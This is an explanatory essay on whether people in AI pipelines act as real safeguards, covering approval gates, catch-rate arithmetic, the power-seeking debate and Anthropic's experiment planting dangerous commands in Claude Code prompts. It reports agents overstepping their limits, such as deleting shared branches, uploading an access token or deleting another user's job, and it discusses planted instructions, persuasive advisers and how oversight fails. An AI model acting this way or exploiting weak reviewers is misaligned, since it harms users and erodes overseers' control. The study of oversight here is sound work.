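# Human participants in AI pipelines as safeguards or as mere components

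## What does a person in an AI pipeline do, and when is that person a safeguard?

People still take part in many of the tasks that AI systems carry out. They set the goal, approve a payment, watch a screen, or do work that the software cannot do. A pipeline is a chain of steps in which AI systems take some steps and people take others, and the common phrase for the people in it is "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the phrase wherever people take an active part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. Regulators and companies often point to these people as a protection against harm from AI systems. How much protection they give depends on what they would do if something dangerous reached their step.

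Programmers who use Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic, can work in a small pipeline of this kind. Claude Code is an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or changing files, to reach a goal. Suppose a programmer asks it to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code that nobody uses any more. The agent lists the branches, writes a command that deletes every branch whose name fits a pattern, and pauses to show the command to the programmer. The programmer can refuse the command or accept it, in which case it runs and the agent goes on to its next step. Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran commands or modified files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription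 plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), but users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

The programmer is an operator, a person who starts a pipeline, supervises it or carries out some of its steps. At the pause, the programmer is also a reviewer, a person whose job is to approve, reject or correct what an AI system proposes or has done. The pause is an approval gate, and each action the agent submits there is a request.

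A request is dangerous if carrying it out would do serious harm, regardless of why the agent made it. Anthropic adapted the branch example from its incident log. The agent targeted the remote branches, the shared copies on a server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In other incidents, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or tried to alter a live database. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do such things: it goes beyond what the user wanted while trying to help, it misjudges how far the effects reach, an attacker has planted instructions in something it read, or it pursues a goal of its own. The reviewer may see much the same line of text in all four cases.

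### The parts people play

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by how much they leave for the user to do, from planning the work and calling on the agent for help to only observing. These levels cover most of the roles a person can have in a pipeline.

Someone gives the pipeline its goal. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, and note that this may be another AI agent. When agents pass work to one another, the person who made the first request may have written one sentence and seen none of the requests that followed.

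A reviewer can approve single actions, as the Claude Code user does, or a whole plan before the work begins. A plan shows the purpose and order of the steps but usually not the exact commands, while a single command gives little idea of what the work will lead to. A reviewer who approves commands one at a time may well miss a harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking steps, and one who approves a sensible plan may well miss a careless command that ruins it. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests for single actions, although a programmer may turn down a plan simply because they would rather build the thing another way.

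People can also watch while the agent works and step in when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person as "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor and intervene on exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set objectives and review overall performance. The most autonomous agents in Feng and colleagues' scheme leave the user with an activity log and an emergency off-switch. The off-switch is powerful, but the user needs a reason to press it, and an unusual action may not be reason enough, since many are harmless.

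An auditor acts later still. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where software flags possible bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the software's errors for the current patient, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a slow decline in the software's accuracy. Auditing can prevent future harm and sometimes reverse harm already done. An administrator may be able to restore a deleted branch, but nobody can reliably recall a confidential file that an agent has posted on a public site.

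Finally, people carry out steps by hand. In Feng and colleagues' running example, an agent prepares a report on the economic effects of AI, and the user supplies passwords, decides whether to get a paywalled article, or analyses the data personally. If the user does not supply the key to an analysis tool, the agent changes its analysis to work without the tool, so the user's contribution is useful but the plan does not depend on it.

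One person often has several of these roles at once. An agent's user wants the task finished but is also supposed to question each step, and Mitchell and colleagues consider this double role one of the main difficulties of overseeing agents. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring manager who must invite the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that assesses them. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the unfairness alone.

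### Kinds of approval gate

Developers have designed the approval step in several ways. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compare some of them in a report on agents that accompanies the *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on its user's behalf, requests confirmation before an action with real-world consequences, switches to a "watch mode" on sensitive sites such as email, where the user must actively supervise it, and declines some high-risk tasks entirely. Amazon Web Services lets developers choose between a plain confirmation and a "return of control", in which the person changes the details of the action or adds missing context before anything runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each action.

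These designs depend on the person to very different degrees. If the agent declines a task, the task stays undone however careless the user is. Watch mode ensures that someone is present, which helps only if they are paying attention. A plain confirmation depends entirely on the reviewer's judgement, but the software cannot detect whether the reviewer used any, because it resumes on any explicit, recorded decision, including a thoughtless click.

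An approval gate also covers only the actions that are sent to it. Singapore's government framework for agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. Somebody has to implement these triggers in software, and Feng and colleagues list as an open problem that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its own actions are consequential. An action that nobody has classed as consequential goes ahead without human review.

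### The counterfactual test

A person in an AI pipeline is a safeguard if their judgement would stop a dangerous plan. This test applies even if no dangerous plan ever arises. A person whose judgement would not stop one is a mere component, even if the pipeline requires their step or keeps a record of it.

Writers on human oversight define its success in similar terms. For the EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, effective oversight has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Gaube and colleagues measure success by how much oversight reduces the frequency and severity of harm. The counterfactual wording also covers the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. While every command is harmless, a programmer who reads each line and one who clicks without looking can leave identical logs, but only the first is a safeguard. Feng and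 colleagues make a related point about safety tests of whether an agent can earn money by itself. They argue that an agent that fails alone but succeeds once its user gives a simple approval poses similar risks to one that needs no user.

Another case from Anthropic's log shows what passing the test requires. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster of computers, picked the job with the closest matching name, and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. To stop that deletion at a gate, a reviewer must first be able to see who owns the job, which a prompt with only the command and a job number does not show. The reviewer must then notice the owner's name and understand what it means. Gaube and colleagues treat availability, detection and interpretation as separate preconditions because each can fail while the others hold. The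 owner's name may be on the screen, but a tired user may skip it, or a new employee may read it without knowing that it belongs to a colleague.

The person needs enough time, too. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and that in the extreme case the option to override disappears before anybody can use it. The person also needs authority, meaning that refusing changes what happens. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to change the outcome, such as a broken stop button or objections that nobody at the workplace acts on. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, like stopping a whole production line.

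A person may also fail to intervene because the options for doing so are unattractive. A reviewer who must file a report after each override, and expects to have no good explanation for it, may let a doubtful output stand. That reviewer fails as a safeguard despite seeing the problem, understanding it and having the power to act. A person who doesn't want to prevent the harm also fails as a safeguard. Sterz and colleagues therefore list fitting intentions as a requirement alongside causal power, knowledge of the situation and self-control. They give the example of a racist official who oversees an admissions system and overrides it to keep people out. Similarly, an operator who wants the harm to happen is not a safeguard against it, however carefully they read each request.

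A person is therefore a safeguard only against particular harms. A programmer may be certain to stop a command that erases their own files and very unlikely to notice one that copies a password into a log. Even for a particular harm, the person usually has only some probability of preventing it, and Sterz and colleagues likewise treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

A pipeline can also have several reviewers. If two people would each have stopped the plan, removing either one changes nothing, so a strict reading of "the outcome depends on it" would make both superfluous. It is more sensible to ask whether the outcome would depend on each reviewer if the plan had reached them and nobody else would stop it. This also helps identify the opposite problem, in which each of two reviewers relies on the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they worked through a hiring system with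 two designated overseers, where responsibility could become so diffuse that neither would take it.

### Measuring a reviewer

Four measures make the test quantitative. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves. The catch rate, c, is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses. The base rate, p, is the share of all requests that are dangerous. It depends on the agent and the work, and the reviewer cannot influence it when deciding on a request.

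If N requests arrive, N × p of them are dangerous on average, and the reviewer misses a fraction 1 − c of those. The expected number of dangerous actions let through is therefore

N × p × (1 − c).

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves the rest, for an approval rate of 99.9%. A reviewer who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%, only 0.1 percentage points higher, but lets through all ten dangerous requests. The table adds two reviewers who make mistakes.

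| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99.9% | 0 |
| Never looks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 3% | 3% | 97.0% | 9.7 |
| Careful, with some needless refusals | 90% | 3% | 96.9% | 1 |

The last two reviewers have almost the same approval rate, but one lets through nearly ten times as many dangerous actions as the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users also approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone cannot establish whether those users are paying attention, but the catch rate can. Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% in one experiment with planted commands. At that rate, between eight and nine of the ten dangerous actions would go through.

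An approval rate is informative when the base rate of dangerous requests is known and high. A reviewer catches a dangerous request by refusing it, so the catch rate can't exceed the share of all requests refused divided by the base rate. If 5% of requests were dangerous and a reviewer approved 97% of all requests, the reviewer caught at most 60% of the dangerous ones and let through at least 40%. If only 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, the same calculation would give a ceiling far above 100%, so the approval rate would not limit the catch rate.

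False alarms matter because a reviewer can raise the catch rate just by refusing more requests. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory, the psychology of picking out faint signals from noise, to separate a person's ability to detect errors from their tendency to report them. When danger is rare, even a small tendency to over-report produces many false alarms for each real catch. The careful reviewer in the table refuses about 300 safe requests to catch nine dangerous ones, or about 33 for each one caught.

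The formula gives an average, but where a single bad action would be a disaster, the chance of at least one miss matters more. The careful reviewer averages one miss over 10,000 requests, which means a chance of about 63% that at least one dangerous action gets through, if the misses are independent. The formula also treats c as fixed, but a reviewer's attention may fade as N grows, and an agent with its own goal might choose requests that the reviewer is likely to miss. Finally, the formula counts only the actions that reach the reviewer. If a share g of all dangerous actions does, the pipeline stops only g × c of them, so a reviewer with a 90% catch rate who sees half of the dangerous actions leaves 55% unstopped.

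Approval rates are easy to collect because the software logs every click. Catch rates are harder to collect because a reviewer who misses a dangerous request does not report it. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, an organisation would need about 50,000 requests to observe fifty dangerous ones, and it would still have to find out which ones they were. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Such tests take money and effort. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe how anyone who has to verify oversight must choose between a checklist, which is simple but may be ineffective, and an empirical test, which is costly and needs repeating in each setting where people oversee AI.

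## Why might human participants keep an AI pipeline within bounds?

Some writers on AI claim that the people in a pipeline limit what the whole pipeline can do or pursue, so that it cannot carry out a large harmful plan unchecked. A pipeline with such limits is bounded. This claim is broader than a catch rate, which describes how one reviewer handles one kind of request. It comes up mostly in a dispute over whether advanced AI systems will try to take power from people.

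### The power-seeking argument and the pipelines it leaves out

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the worry about power-seeking AI as an argument with six premises. By power, Carlsmith means whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, such as money, computing capacity and not being switched off. An AI system that plans towards an objective therefore has a reason to gain and keep power, almost regardless of what the objective is. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does nothing to prevent the cleanup. Carlsmith first put the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by seeking power by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

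The argument concerns systems with three properties. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model lets it predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or if people tried to turn it off.

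Carlsmith allows that a system with advanced capabilities may consist of many smaller ones working together, but says that together they should be able to automate the tasks almost fully. A pipeline that still needs people for an essential part of the work falls outside this definition. For example, an AI system might design a chemical plant but need engineers to survey the site and correct the drawings. Carlsmith also counts organisations made up mainly of humans, such as nations and corporations, as "human", though he warns that this does not necessarily make them harmless. He argues that human abilities constrain such organisations and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a corporation without people.

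Whether this exclusion offers any protection depends on what the people do. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several AI systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into smaller tasks. The systems plan strategically only in combination. He notes that people could do some of this work, including the oversight, and might be a useful check.

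Suppose the company replaces the third system with a human panel. The panel changes what the company does if it rejects illegal plans, but if it approves every plan, it only delays them a little. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that where the human step does not meaningfully constrain the system, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI system performs it.

Carlsmith's definition of advanced capabilities can be read as depending on what the people in a pipeline contribute. If engineers do work that the AI parts cannot do, the AI parts fall short of automating the task. But if a panel only gives permission, the AI parts can already do the task, and the company could run it without people tomorrow by deleting one step. Such a pipeline arguably has advanced capabilities already, so Carlsmith's argument applies to it almost fully unless the panel would actually refuse something.

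### Drexler's case for human choice

The most developed case that people can stay in charge of very capable AI is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, and some of which develop new services. Together they could do anything a single all-purpose agent could, with people choosing the goals.

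Drexler thinks people can benefit from AI without giving up control of strategic decisions, even though a firm or an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that does not. He accepts that competitors who insist on human control of what he calls tactical decisions will probably lose, because a person cannot guide a missile or trade shares at the speed of a computer. Strategic decisions carry higher stakes and allow more time, and it is often unclear what would count as the best result. For these decisions, a system that can make excellent choices can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

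Human choice need not slow the response to events. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. People can approve in advance how a system should react, with a great deal of flexibility for extraordinary circumstances. For a real surprise, which Drexler expects to be rare, a leader could make "a quick, gut choice" from a menu of options. He concludes that senior decision makers will probably keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, because handing over higher-level decisions brings more risk and less benefit.

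This explains how a leader could keep the last word with little effort, but not whether that would stop a dangerous plan. Suppose the menu has five options, and one has a dangerous flaw that a quick reading would miss. A leader who chooses on instinct will pick it about one time in five if all five look equally good. If all five have the flaw, even a careful leader will stop the plan only if willing to reject the whole menu.

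An AI system that drafts the options for a person to choose from could also slant them. If developers optimise an AI adviser for results, it will favour the advice with the highest P × V, where P is the probability that the client follows the advice and V is the value of the outcome if they do, assuming that nothing is gained or lost if they don't. Good advice with a value of 10 that clients accept half the time scores 5, while worse advice with a value of 8, worded so that clients accept it 90% of the time, scores 7.2. Drexler proposes scoring advice by V alone. The better advice then wins by 10 to 8, and persuasive wording doesn't raise the score.

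The solution depends on developers choosing to use it. Drexler himself warns that competition may favour advisers that appeal to clients over advisers that help them, much as it favours false news that holds people's attention. The scores must also accurately reflect the client's interests. If the adviser misjudges V, or measures it by something other than those interests, removing the incentive to persuade will not remove the bad option from the options offered.

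Drexler argues that people can oversee AI research without taking part in every step. If AI systems develop better techniques for building AI systems, each improvement can speed up the next, and a person who had to approve each one would hold up the whole loop. He distinguishes three kinds of human involvement. Participation means acting inside the loop, which may delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching such things as information flow, resource use and the abilities of the resulting components, in order to intervene if necessary. Guidance and monitoring can take place outside the loop, so a developer can give up participation for speed and keep the other two. Drexler adds that basic research need not affect the outside world directly, and that the applications that do affect it will often call for extensive human involvement anyway.

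A monitor outside the loop has a weaker position than a reviewer at a gate. At a gate, nothing happens until the reviewer acts, but a loop that does not wait will carry on unless the monitor notices a problem in time. A monitor who needs a day to examine each new component can examine them all if the loop produces one a day, but only 1 in 24 if it produces one an hour. The monitor falls further behind as the loop speeds up, unless other AI systems do most of the watching. Drexler expects AI to help with criticism and monitoring, but he leaves the details of monitoring and intervention in fast research to later work. Someone must also make sure that the research has no direct effect on the world, because an agent with internet access can do damage while it is still running experiments.

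Drexler calls human oversight a source of value in design work. An AI system that designs a building has to find out what the client wants, propose something and revise it. The client's judgement is part of the job because the aim is to give people what they want. In medical research, laws and institutional rules typically require human oversight of clinical use and of experiments on living subjects. AI tools could make this oversight easier by describing how proposals would affect people and by directing limited human attention to the features people are likely to object to.

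A client has a strong reason to reject a building that will fall down, but a much weaker one to prevent harm to others. The owner of a cheap factory, for example, may not mind what it discharges into the river. So if oversight survives because it benefits the people who pay for it, it will survive most reliably against harms they would notice and suffer themselves. Drexler acknowledges that even effective oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems, because systems that provide what people think they want can still have bad results.

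### A chief executive with nothing to add

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, doubted that people would stay in their positions. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) predicted significant pressure to reduce human involvement for efficiency. His example is a chief executive who cannot improve on the strategy that one AI system proposes or on how another carries it out. He wrote that there would no longer be any reason to have that chief executive. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

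Drexler had argued that a company can afford to keep its chief executive, and Ngo asked what the company would get in return. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, who had summarized Drexler's report, replied in an online discussion of Ngo's post. He agreed with Ngo about decisions that need a quick response, such as in surgery or combat. For strategic decisions, he "weakly" expected people to stay in the loop in nearly all important cases, at least until the world had achieved something on the scale of curing cancer or ending global poverty. He compared this to his own use of Google Maps, where he basically always follows the directions but checks that they don't take him down a closed road.

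Shah also considered whether companies with AI chief executives would outcompete the rest. He did not think this would matter much, because AI advisers would do most of the thinking and a human chief executive would only have to check that the result made sense, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

Ngo replied that being "in the loop" in this sense is irrelevant, because the AI would act on its own while a person stood ready to stop it. The AI would be like today's chief executives, and the people like their boards of directors. Shah answered that people have significant control over current chief executives, compared with the control they would have over a superintelligent system pursuing its own long-term goal. Ngo also worried that an AI might do the job well without anyone knowing whether it cared about moral limits or respected them only as long as public opinion required it. Shah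 accepted that an AI chief executive would be risky, but thought this risk markedly different from that of a system that pursues one goal without limit.

Both comparisons depend on what the person can find out. A driver sees the barrier across a closed road before any harm is done. Someone checking a company's five-year plan has no such clear sign, and may have no independent evidence at all if AI systems also prepared the figures. Boards can control chief executives without inspecting each decision because they have other sources of information, such as auditors and employees who complain. They can also dismiss an executive, who needs the cooperation of many other people to run the company. If AI systems took over the implementation too, as in Ngo's example, a board would lose much of this control. I therefore put less weight on the name of the position than Ngo and Shah do. Being able to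 press a stop button may be very useful to someone who gets early and trustworthy signs of trouble.

### Control as the work that remains

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) also expect people to stay in control, but they do not rely on anyone checking each decision. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think the danger comes from power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people can prevent capable systems from acquiring too much of it.

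Critics of approval gates argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. In most cases, they say, the person ends up approving actions without scrutiny, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer controls that demand less human attention. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, and monitoring can alert a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour. Circuit breakers stop operations at a preset limit, and the "least privilege" principle gives a system access only to what its task requires.

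Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of control, together with specifying what the AI systems should do. They cite factories as a precedent. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, whereas many factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and respond to breakdowns. However, some of the controls they favour, such as circuit breakers, work even if nobody is paying attention at the critical moment. A circuit breaker keeps the pipeline within bounds because somebody chose a sensible limit beforehand, and having a person in the pipeline adds nothing to that.

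Narayanan and Kapoor describe the wish to let AI systems do larger tasks from end to end as an "ever-present temptation". They expect businesses to resist it mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using, and they expect regulation to help. Their evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has the best safety record, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped to cause these outcomes. But a car crash is visible and easy to trace to a company, and many harms from AI agents may be neither. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI, so their analysis leaves out some of the tactical decisions that Drexler expected people to give up.

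Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people who work with AI are, in any sense that matters, at least as intelligent as the AI alone. The strongest published objection, made in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), is that this claim is roughly true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the pair of person and AI. The pair can get better while the person contributes less and less, as happened in chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and he maintained until at least 2017 that they beat the strongest computer alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human had become useless by around 2013.

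Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' success at chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most work. The reply's counterexample is protein structure prediction, where speed was not the obstacle. Human accuracy levelled off at about 40%, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

A chess player who adds nothing to a human-computer team's strength can still stop the game, so chess does not show that people lose control. But it does weaken two of the reasons for expecting control to last. First, if a person no longer improves the result, a company has less reason to pay for them, and the remaining reason is the harm they prevent. Second, a player who cannot improve on the computer's moves may be unable to tell a blunder from a brilliant move, and a reviewer has to make that kind of judgment.

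The same reply doubts that the market will restrain anyone in a race. Even a company that cares about safety may tolerate errors to move faster, because it believes the world will be safer if it wins. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises a different objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and eventually to become so capable that claims about its limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that forecast, but they proposed their division of labour only for a world with advanced AI short of superintelligence, and they say they do not know what comes after that.

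*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that interest in the earlier essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, since a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, one impressive model would not refute the essay. Evidence about whether people stop dangerous plans, and whether organisations keep those people, bears more directly on the essay's claim about control.

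It is less clear how much control they have in mind. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems that chief executives could defer to on most or all of their big decisions. This is a commentator's summary and may not represent his view fairly. If it is accurate, the chief executives he foresees would be hard to distinguish from the one Ngo described.

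### Four conditions

These views all require the same four conditions for human participants to keep a pipeline within bounds. The first is dependence, meaning that the dangerous plan cannot proceed without a person. Carlsmith's definition is based on whether a task needs people at all, and Drexler's leader makes a decision that nobody else can make. Monitoring provides only weak dependence, because a plan goes ahead if the monitor is absent, whereas a plan that needs a person's approval waits for it.

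Recognition means the person can tell that the plan is dangerous. Shah's driver easily meets this condition, but Drexler's hurried leader may not. Someone who gets all their information from the system that made the plan may not either. Refusal means the person can and will stop the plan, which takes authority, a willingness to use it, and some resistance to a persuasive adviser. The catch rate measures recognition and refusal together.

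Persistence means the organisation keeps the person in that place. Ngo's objection and the replies about competition and racing both concern persistence. Claude Code's move to an automated check by default is a small example of how an organisation can take people out of a step.

People stop a dangerous plan only if all four conditions hold, so the probabilities multiply. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that people stop the plan is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, and roughly one plan in three succeeds. With perfect dependence and persistence, the chance equals the catch rate, which was far below 90% in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. Persistence also has to hold year after year. If an organisation has a 10% chance each year of removing a particular check, the chance that the check is still there after ten years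 is about 35%.

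## How often do people stop a dangerous action that an AI agent asks them to approve?

Anthropic published the largest direct measurement in August 2026, together with its decision to make an automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it could not do any damage.

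Anthropic reports that 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command and the rest approved it. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

The overall figure is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so most testers probably saw the command fairly early. Anthropic estimates that its prompts ask developers for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, so 5% may be the better guess for someone near the upper end of that range. Loss of attention may not fully explain the decline. Anthropic does not say that it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

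Anthropic also ran the 1,053 commands through Claude Code's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions.

### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports a change the company announced in the same article. Anthropic also decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous. According to its earlier description of the classifier, the classifier's instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending internal data outside the company. If the planted commands came from the same categories, the test was easier for the classifier than one using unforeseen dangers would have been.

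The classifier's 89% catch rate in the experiment is broadly in line with its results in other tests, although Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests. In the earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked a newer version, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier missed 7% of Apollo's attacks. The early version also blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so it did not reach its catch rate by blocking almost everything.

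Anthropic published no such false alarm rate for the testers, and some of their 143 refusals may have had little to do with danger. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts equally often, the danger raised their refusal rate by only about ten or eleven percentage points.

The artificial setting could have distorted the result in either direction. People have little reason to protect a research vendor's files, but they may also be more careful than usual when they know that someone is evaluating them. The testers' skills matter too, because someone who can't read a command may approve it even after looking at it for a full minute. Anthropic calls the testers professional testers in its text but developers in the chart caption.

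The experiment also cannot distinguish between two explanations for the 13.6% average, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Perhaps about one person in seven reads every prompt properly and the rest never do, or perhaps everyone reads properly about one time in seven. A company could find the good reviewers and give them the important decisions only in the first case.

Anthropic conceded in its earlier article that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In its August announcement, it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

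### What a person adds to the classifier

A company could keep the person and add the classifier, so that an action runs only if both approve it. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
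|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Adding the person would have reduced the number that got through from 116 to 110.

Human approval adds little to the classifier mainly because the testers caught few dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16, and the combined catch rate would still have been only 90.5%. They refused 6 of the 116, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked. If each tester's command counts as a separate trial, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw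 the same few commands, and Anthropic does not state how many different ones it used.

The likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look like routine work, which makes them hard for both people and classifiers to recognise. People used as a backstop for software help only when they catch what it misses. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if they were independent, would make the combination look safer than it is.

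An attentive reviewer who refused 60% of the 116 commands the classifier missed would add much more, raising the combined catch rate to 95.6% and cutting the number getting through to about 46. A reviewer's value therefore depends almost entirely on how many of these missed commands, the hardest cases, they refuse, and much less on their overall average.

### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic also has data from people doing their own work. They approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article, though the two counts may cover different groups of users. They reject only 3% of single actions but 39% of plans, in which Claude describes a whole piece of work before starting it. This is evidence that users don't accept whatever appears on the screen.

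A dangerous action can run without any prompt. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. As an illustration, if dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions and the other 75% of sessions showed all of them to the user, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean that users stop about 10% of all dangerous actions (0.75 × 13.6%).

To see whether manual approval leads to more harm in practice, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of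 at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the classifier. The gap persisted at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This comparison is observational, because users chose their own mode. They may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends, and riskier work would produce more harm under any kind of review. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 classifier sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 classifier sessions, and the ranking would reverse. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. The grader was also a model, and its mistakes might differ between the two kinds of session.

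The manual sessions are still informative on their own because they include serious harm that users had not asked for, in a mode meant to let users prevent it. Some of those actions may have run under a standing permission, and others after a user clicked to approve them. The data do not show how many similar actions users refused.

### A study in which people refused more

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher figure in a different group. Yan recruited American adults through UserTesting, an online research service, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The analysis covered 113 people, each of whom supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, of which the day's tasks required 11, such as booking a ride to the airport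 for $35. The other 7 were overreach, actions nobody had asked for, such as offering to buy a lounge pass or read the user's private messages.

One group of 34 people had to approve or deny all 18 actions. They blocked about 60% of the overreach (the catch rate, in the terms used for Claude Code's reviewers) and about 6% of the required actions (the false alarm rate), so they were clearly telling the two kinds of request apart.

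Refusal rates varied by action. Only 4 of the 34 people denied a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which few people would consider dangerous. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach. The action they denied most often was a public post announcing that they were travelling, which 27 of them refused. About a third approved each of the other actions, including reading their bank transactions and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

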